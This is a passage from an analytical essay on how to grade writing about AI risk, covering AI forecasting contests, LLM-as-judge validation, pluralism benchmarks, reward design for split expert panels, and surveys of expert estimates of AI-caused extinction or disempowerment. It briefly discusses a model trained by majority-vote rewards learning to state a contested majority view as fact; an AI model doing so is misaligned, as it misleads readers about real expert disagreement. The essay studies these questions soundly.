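Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' score in each round. A score of zero would be a tie:

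| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings.

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) found bots in first place and in five of the top ten places that August, and AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with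 an AI forecasting company, treats these contests as exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

The argument over whether AI models match superforecasters is mostly about ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. Half its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation.

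A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams usually do better. It also objected that many questions were easy to answer from databases, and that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but these criticisms are fair. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had complained of the opposite bias, because the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

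In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the suspicion about copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price with each market question. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

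So most of these systems would have done better by copying the crowd. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts on AI risk, where there is no good crowd to copy. A market can't pay people who bet correctly on human extinction, so its price would be weak evidence of the risk.

### An AI forecast as the reference answer

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and lists types of question on which its skill is still uncertain. Three of them matter here:

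- *Conditional questions.* When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.
- *Causal questions.* These ask what a policy would change, as in the example of a pause. Researchers at the institute are studying them with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
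- *AI progress.* In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. It did, so their Brier score was 0.90. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

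A claim about AI catastrophe usually involves the third type, and a claim about how to prevent one involves all three.

There is still a good case for using an AI forecast as a grader's *reference credence*, the probability the grader compares a text against. Such forecasts are cheap and available for almost any claim. In the July post, Alexander used one system to forecast whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A second system's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. He suggested that such systems could become the "opinion layer" of AI, because people can choose a forecasting method for its record on checkable questions rather than its politics.

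Alexander then asked the two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports efforts to get such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable. He admitted that this looked bad. A writer whose article lost points for being too hopeful about the treaty could make the same excuse, and a grader would have trouble refuting it.

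A grader who used these numbers would be doing proxy scoring with an AI system as the proxy, so honest writers would get the best scores only if the system's forecasts were unbiased. There is now decent evidence that the bias is small for events in the next few months, but for AI progress the evidence points to a bias towards forecasting slower progress than actually happens. Agreement between two systems doesn't do much to rule out bias, because they may use similar models and read the same websites. Writers could also get full marks without thinking about the question, by asking the same system before publishing and copying its answer.

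Publishing the AI forecast next to the text, without turning it into a grade, would avoid some of this. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something similar for political events. It shows forecasts by three AI companies' systems, with the systems' reasoning, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can see where the forecasts differ and judge the reasons.

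For a claim such as "The company will release the model by March", a grader could use an AI forecast as a temporary reference and replace it with the outcome in March. Any error in the forecast would affect grades for a few months, or for more than seventy years if the claim were about 2100.

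## Fifth view: let the grade record the disagreement

Suppose ten qualified people grade two claims from 1 to 5. All ten give the first claim a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both claims average 3, which hides the disagreement over the second, so supporters of the fifth view would publish all the grades.

On the fifth view, if qualified graders still disagree about a claim after careful work, the spread of their grades is the result. The other views either look for the right grade or decline to give one. Reducing the spread to one grade requires someone to settle the dispute or pick a formula that does, and defensible formulas can give very different answers, as they did when used to pool the worried group's and the sceptics' estimates.

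A spread also shows changes that a verdict would miss. If a panel moves from six against four to nine against one as new experiments come in, readers can see a contested claim become settled, even though the majority verdict stays the same. A spread also makes manipulation easier to spot. On a scale from 0 to 100, a grader who thinks a claim deserves 60 can lower a ten-person average by 6 points by giving it 0. Readers who see all ten grades will notice the outlier.

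### Error, vague rules and real disagreement

Grades can also differ because of mistakes or a badly written rubric, and a spread that mixes these causes with real disagreement will mislead people. Suppose ten experts grade the claim "Present alignment methods will fail on superhuman AI", where alignment methods are the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. Six grade it accurate and four grade it inaccurate.

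Some of the four may have made an error, such as reading "present methods" as "all possible methods". They would change their grade if someone pointed out the error, so the organisers should correct it rather than publish the grade as a dissenting opinion.

Others may have understood the rubric differently. "Fail" could mean that a system sometimes does harm, or that people permanently lose control of it. Two experts with identical beliefs about AI could grade the claim differently because they read the word differently, and a clearer rubric would resolve that disagreement.

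Experts who read the sentence the same way and make no mistakes may still disagree. One may expect today's methods to fail once people can no longer check a system's work, while another expects weaker AI systems to do the checking. No change to the rubric would remove this disagreement, and it is the only kind that belongs in the published spread.

This sorting could change the split a lot. If one of the four misread the claim, and two others would accept it under the organisers' intended meaning of "fail", the panel is really nine against one. Clearer wording can also reveal disagreement, because experts who agree on a vague sentence may have understood it in incompatible ways.

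### Letting graders accept more than one answer

A single grader may also think two grades are both reasonable for the same text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the rubric allows this. Most studies use *forced choice*, in which each grader must pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which graders mark every option they consider reasonable.

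Forced choice loses information, as two invented panels show:

| Grades the expert considers reasonable | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "accurate" | 6 | 3 |
| Only "inaccurate" | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 6 |
| **Share who accept "accurate"** | 60% | 90% |
| **Share who accept "inaccurate"** | 40% | 70% |

If the six undecided experts in Panel B had to choose and split evenly, both panels would report six against four, even though Panel A is firmly divided and most of Panel B thinks the claim could go either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work back from forced choices to the response sets unless the instructions tell graders what to do when several options seem right.

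This matters when developers choose a model grader, because they usually pick the one that agrees best with people. There are four main ways to measure that agreement:

| Graders give | Researchers combine the grades into | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| One option | The most common option | How often people and the model match, or Cohen's kappa |
| One option | The share choosing each option | KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are |
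| All reasonable options | A list of options that enough graders accept | Coverage, which compares the lists |
| All reasonable options | The share accepting each option | Mean squared error |

Suppose the human experts are Panel B and a model's repeated answers match Panel A's. Both forced-choice measures would show perfect agreement, but the squared error would be (0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.18, where 0 is perfect.

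Guerdan and colleagues compared such measures on 11 grading tasks with nine commercial models. Graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader of toxic comments, but forced choice ranked it seventh. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, though its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. Both models are now old, but forced choice could misrank newer ones for the same reason.

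The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose a negative grade would also have accepted a positive one. They tried a range of rates based on how the models behaved. When they assumed that people seldom accept both grades, KL divergence did nearly as well as the response-set measures. The framework also covers only scales with separate options, not scores from 1 to 100.

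Their simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it. This would work for AI risk if the rubric reserves "maybe" for graders who themselves find both answers reasonable. Nobody in Panel A would choose it, and averaging Panel A's grades into a "maybe" would record an opinion that none of its members hold.

### When a model picks the meaning

A model grader can make a vague rubric look precise. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. One of their examples is "legitimate viewpoints" in OpenAI's rubric for political bias. Political traditions differ over which viewpoints are legitimate, so the model has to choose an interpretation before it can give a score,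 and readers can't tell from the score which one it chose.

They divide the possible harms into three levels. The last column applies them to a model that grades texts on AI risk:

| Level | What people may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Practice in weighing meanings, and a say in which meaning prevails | The rubric's writers never discuss whether "AI will end humanity" is a legitimate viewpoint |
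| Output | Sight of the other meanings, and of the value judgement behind the choice | An article gets a low score for bias, and its readers take this as a neutral measurement |
| Ecosystem | Variety in how people and models understand a term | Developers train new models on the grades, and one meaning becomes the default |

The paper is mainly conceptual, and its evidence is better for some of these harms than for others. It cites research showing that models resolve contested terms in particular ways, but relies on popular articles for the worry that society will become less able to tolerate ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

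Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models judged scenarios using rules that Anthropic had written for its AI. The models disagreed on 85% of scenarios when the rule concerned "humanity's benefit". The researchers who ran the experiment treated this as inconsistency and proposed clearer rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects a question on which reasonable people differ, and that agreement among the models might have been worse, because it would have made one answer look uniquely correct.

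Both readings can be right about different scenarios. If it is unclear whether "humanity" includes future generations, whoever wrote the rule can clarify it. If the models disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, a definition won't help. In content moderation, one practical test is to have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts change with the wording, the system sends the case to people. The same test would find badly worded rubrics for AI risk with little effort, but it would miss a disputed assumption that the model makes under every paraphrase.

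### Covering every reasonable view

A related idea applies to the text rather than the grade. *Overton pluralism* is the aim that one answer should cover the whole range of reasonable views on a question. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. The usual score is

coverage = reasonable views represented ÷ all reasonable views

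*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's response represented their view. They also voted on other participants' statements, and the researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. A response counted as covering a view if the group that held it rated the response at least 4 on average.

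The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every view. Combining the best coverage from all eight gave only 0.69. All eight are old by now, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. But a test on AI risk could sensibly copy the method's rule that the people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it, so that a writer gets no credit for a caricature.

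The score also depends on whether rare views count as much as common ones. On gun control, the researchers found six views. A response that covered only the view of the largest group, about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, if all views counted equally, and about 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its support. Across all the questions, a hypothetical response that represented only the largest group would score 0.52 under the proportional weighting, higher than seven of the eight models. A test of pluralism shouldn't rank a one-sided answer so highly, so the unweighted score seems better suited to finding omissions.

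But an unweighted score needs a strict rule for which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, under which a view is reasonable if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive" or if large parts of the population agree with it. Popularity is a sensible test for questions about values, but on AI risk it would count any technical mistake as reasonable if enough people believed it. A rubric for contested factual claims should use only the evidence test.

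Covering many views can also look like bias. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study's ratings of political slant, using 15 political questions that appeared in both studies. The models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is weak evidence because there were only seven models, but one plausible explanation is that a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves most views out.

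Model graders may also miscount views, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains. If a text covers three of the four views in a discussion but the grader counts six views there, the text's score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this effect, and someone who asks about AI risk may well reveal an opinion in the question.

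### Training a model on a six-to-four split

Developers can train a model by having it write many answers, grading them, and making answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. If ten experts grade the answers, how developers combine their grades affects what the model learns to write.

Ten experts split six to four on the earlier claim that present alignment methods will fail on superhuman AI. If that split is real disagreement and the same experts grade each possible answer, the four who reject "They will fail" accept "They will not fail", and all ten accept a true report of the split.

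Under majority vote, an answer earns 1 if more than half of the experts accept it and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the share who accept it. A full distribution is not a single number, so the developer needs a rule for turning it into a reward. One option is to ask what share *s* of the panel the answer says will accept the original claim, and pay

1 − (*s* − 0.6)²

A flat "They will fail" counts as *s* = 1 and a flat "They will not fail" as *s* = 0.

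| Answer | Majority vote | Mean score | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They will fail." | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| "They will not fail." | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| "Experts disagree." | 1 | 1 | No reward without a share |
| "Six of the ten experts think they will fail." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under majority vote, a flat assertion of the majority's opinion already earns full marks. The model gets no extra credit for mentioning the four dissenters, so it may learn to state that opinion as fact.

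If the model has to answer yes or no, training on the mean removes the dissent that the mean seems to preserve. Always answering "They will fail" scores 0.6. A model that gave this answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40% of the time would reflect the panel better but score only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. So the model learns to give the majority's answer every time, just as it would under majority vote.

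If the model can write freely, grading by the mean rewards "Experts disagree" as much as stating the exact split. That answer would also earn full marks on a nine-to-one split, so the model could use it on every question with at least one dissenter. Only the rule based on the full distribution rewards the model for distinguishing a close split from a lopsided one.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce answers of this kind. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a raw language model to be an assistant led it to give longer responses, which combined information that the raw model had spread over several answers. But including more views in an answer is easier than reporting how many experts hold each one.

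A limit of the distribution rule is that it teaches a model to predict the panel. If six experts out of ten accept a claim that a failure will happen, that doesn't mean the chance of failure is 60%. Suppose each expert accepts the claim if their credence is above 50%. If the six have a credence of 55% and the four have 10%, the average is 37%. If the six have 95% and the four have 40%, it is 73%. Both panels split six to four, so a model trained on the split would learn nothing about which panel is closer to the truth.

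### Whose disagreement?

Critics object that the spread depends entirely on who is on the panel. In a hypothetical field, 80% of AI safety researchers and 30% of other machine learning researchers accept the claim about alignment methods. A panel of six safety researchers and four others would, on average, have 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% in favour. With two safety researchers and eight others, the average would be 40%, even though the share of each group that accepts the claim hasn't changed.

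If a field were evenly divided on a claim, a random panel of ten experts would produce six or more votes in favour about 38% of the time. A six-to-four split is therefore poor evidence that most of the field accepts the claim.

These problems are serious, but they don't justify preferring an average or a majority vote, which depend on the same panel and reveal less about it. Publishing each group's results would help, since the figures of 80% and 30% don't depend on how many people the organisers invite from each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something similar for Overton pluralism, with a separate set of viewpoints for each group. It also warns that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how those judges handled their own disagreements.

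That warning applies to the choice of experts. Someone has to decide whether a philosopher, a chip designer or an economist is qualified to grade a claim about alignment methods. A panel that admitted everyone would record a lot of ignorance as disagreement, while a panel drawn from one school might record no disagreement. The fifth view therefore depends on some of the third view's judgements about expertise, but uses them to choose the graders rather than to decide which side is right. Choosing graders is easier, but still contested.

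Critics also complain that a list of ten grades doesn't tell a reader whether an article is accurate. Guerdan and colleagues' approach partly answers this by letting whoever uses the grades set a threshold. A newspaper might add a warning to any claim that at least 30% of qualified graders reject, while a search engine might act only when more than half do. If four of ten qualified graders rejected a claim, the newspaper would add its warning and the search engine would do nothing. Both would use the same published grades, and anyone could see which rule each had applied.

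Casual readers won't set thresholds, so publishers would have to do it for them, which would turn the grade back into a single verdict. Grading would also be expensive, because a panel of ten would have to give 150 grades for an article with 15 contested claims, and sorting out errors and vague wording would take more time. Running one model ten times would be far cheaper, but it would show how much that model's answers vary, which may have little to do with how much experts disagree.

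## Do surveys show what experts believe about AI risk?

The second and third views both depend on knowing what experts think, because a grader needs this to tell whether a text reports expert opinion faithfully and how much the experts agree. Surveys show fairly clearly that many AI researchers see a real chance of human extinction or something about as bad. They are much less reliable on how big researchers think that chance is, because the estimates depend on how the question is worded, who answers and what kind of harm they are asked about.

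### Four questions about extinction

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected the answers in October 2023 and published the full paper in October 2025. The researchers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for about 16 minutes of work, and heard from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

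They asked about catastrophe in four ways. Everyone divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people), assuming someone eventually builds it. Each person also got one of three randomly chosen questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

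| Question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gave extinction a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect it. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) had already corrected this misreading after an earlier survey. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, though other researchers got 2% from a similar group in 2019.

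Losing control of AI is only one way AI could wipe out humanity, so the chance in the third row can't be higher than the chance in the second. Yet the answers were four percentage points higher. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap that size could be luck. But answers for the narrower event should have been lower, so respondents probably weren't drawing fine distinctions.

The paper by Grace and colleagues supports both "More than half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more" and "Most AI researchers put the risk below 10%". The cut-off is also unclear, because they write "at least" 10% in the abstract and "greater than" 10% in a later section, apparently about the same figures. Many people choose round numbers, so leaving out everyone who said exactly 10% could lower the shares a lot.

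A writer can also choose among accurate findings that leave quite different impressions:

- 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.
- 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.
- 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.
- 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

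These groups overlap. Nearly half of the optimists in the first group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. An article that reported only the first and third findings would be accurate in every sentence, but its readers would conclude that AI researchers aren't worried.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, so the answers are a poor guide to what will happen. This matters less under the second view, where a grader only needs to know what the experts believe. Under the third view, a grader would have to decide how much weight to give these guesses.

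### The same future, 69 years apart

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. The survey contains two large ones, both in forecasts of when AI will overtake people.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The dates for tasks and occupations should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

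Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and the wording may not be the only cause. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first might well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

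The second framing effect came from the format of the answer. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half saw three numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for the question about tasks) and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves:

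| Format | Years until a 50% chance | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities shown, respondent gives years | 17 | 2040 |
| Years shown, respondent gives probabilities | 34 | 2057 |
| Both groups combined | 24 | 2047 |

The widely quoted date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups, and neither group's answers give that date on their own. Some respondents probably had no date in mind until they read the question, in which case the format helped create the belief that the survey was supposed to measure.

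A grader whose reference answer was 2047 would mark down a writer who said 2116, although both dates come from the same survey. A rubric for the second view should therefore require writers to say which survey question their date answers, or at least accept any answer the survey supports.

The extinction answers varied much less, with medians of 5% or 10% under all four wordings. That is somewhat reassuring, but respondents were asked for percentages each time, so the results don't show whether a different format would have changed their answers.

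### The 85% who didn't answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out the critics' case. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

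Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

Dietterich's objection applies to only one of the four extinction questions. The other three don't include the assumption he objects to, and their medians were at least as high. Van Erven's objection is more damaging under the third view than under the second, because a bare probability gives a grader no argument to weigh. Katja Grace, who led the survey, told the magazine that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

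Mitchell was partly right about who answers the survey. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But among those who did respond, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, about the same as the 58% of all respondents who did. The figure was 48% for people with 20 or more years in their current field. These comparisons don't address her point about ethics conferences, because the survey didn't invite people who published only there.

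A more obvious worry is that people who fear AI are keener to fill in a survey about it. Grace, in *FAQ*, gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

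The last reason is the strongest, because people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined out of concern about it.

A table in the paper's appendix seems to show a different relationship between thought and worry, but it is probably wrong. It reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those two groups would then include about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 people in the whole sample who gave at least 10%, leaving almost nobody among the nearly 1,000 people in between.

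Grace's arguments work well against a large bias, but a modest one would be enough to change the headline. If 58% of the 15% who responded gave at least 5%, they make up 8.7% of everyone invited. For half of all invitees to be at 5% or more, the other 41.3 percentage points must come from the 85% who didn't respond, and

41.3 ÷ 85 ≈ 49%.

If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%, the true median is below 5%. That share is only nine percentage points lower than among respondents. The statement "The median AI researcher says 5%" would then be false, though many AI researchers would still be worried.

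Grace replies that she has little reason to please any particular funder, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. The anonymised data are public, so critics can check the analysis, but not how people would have answered different questions.

A simpler problem is that the answers may be out of date. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but her FAQ lists those results only as "coming soon". Opinion in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, though the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. A text that cites the 5% as current opinion without giving the year should lose a point.

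### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest framing effect in this field comes from surveys of the public. Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. It later asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities before they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

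| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first row changed by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000.

This 5% is easily confused with the 5% from AI Impacts, which came from AI researchers and was about AI. This one came from the public and covers every cause of extinction, so it would be wrong to cite the drop as a finding about experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, describes the people in the public survey as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US.

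The institute also changed two things at once. The 1-in-X format may have lowered the answers, or the examples may have done so by making tiny probabilities seem normal. Separating the two effects would take four groups, including one that got percentages with the examples and one that got 1-in-X without them.

The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, isn't clearly a better measure of what respondents believe. It implies that human extinction by 2100 is less likely than a random newborn becoming president. But asking for a percentage pushes answers upward, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million.

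Grace thinks it's unlikely that AI researchers who wrote 5% meant something much smaller. Someone who had one in a million in mind and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. And people who had thought more about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other rare dangers, didn't give lower answers. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the huge drop only once.

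These are good arguments against rounding up, but they are weaker for a respondent who has no number in mind and wants to say "unlikely, but possible". That respondent could express this as 5% on a percentage scale, but might choose one in a million after reading about lightning. Someone could test this cheaply by giving each format to half of a sample of AI researchers. Without such a test, a careful writer can say that the median researcher *answered* 5%, which is a slightly weaker claim than saying that the median researcher *believes* it.

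### Other experts and other catastrophes

In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

AI Impacts asked a similar question about the next 100 years, and the median researcher answered 5%. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from who answered, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely build a career on preventing it. But the people at the summit had also thought about the risk far more than most AI researchers, only 10% of whom said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. "Experts put the risk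 at 25%" and "Experts put the risk at 5%" are both too vague to grade unless the writer says which experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on a broader mix of people. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

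The institute found no discernible differences between the four groups of experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The experts were forecasting AI progress rather than catastrophe, but the results suggest that the balance between economists and computer scientists matters less than whether the organisers recruit people who already work on preventing disaster.

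Within each group, the experts disagree a great deal, and each expert is also unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the total variation in forecasts to each. The usual way to split variation like this is

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates.

Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2040 and another in 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between them is also 100, for a total of 200. A writer who reports only that "estimates run from 2040 to 2060" leaves out the variance within each forecast and makes both experts sound surer than they are.

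LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025 with their answers in April and May 2026. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

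The panel's next round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. It reports the median expert's estimated probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work in the rapid one.

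| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The headline "Experts expect an AI disaster by 2050" could be true or badly wrong, depending on which of the two events "disaster" refers to.

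The surveys are hard to compare because each has its own definition of harm:

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
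| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The table doesn't show whether LEAP's experts are more or less worried than the AI researchers, because the third row covers different outcomes from the first two. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would count only in the first two rows. A pandemic that terrorists used AI to start would count only in the third if it killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt.

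Risk estimates can change severalfold depending on how the catastrophe is defined. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Grace acknowledges a related weakness in the AI Impacts survey. Its questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction. A strict grader should therefore mark down the common summary that "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%."

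Survey questions that don't ask for a probability are no easier to interpret. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36% agreed that it was "plausible" for AI to cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who put the chance at 5% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed.

### How a 23% share became a 23% chance

To turn LEAP's 2% and 10% into one overall estimate, we would need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. In November 2025, the institute seemed to have published that number. It wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. Anyone who ignored the moderate scenario could then calculate

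0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%.

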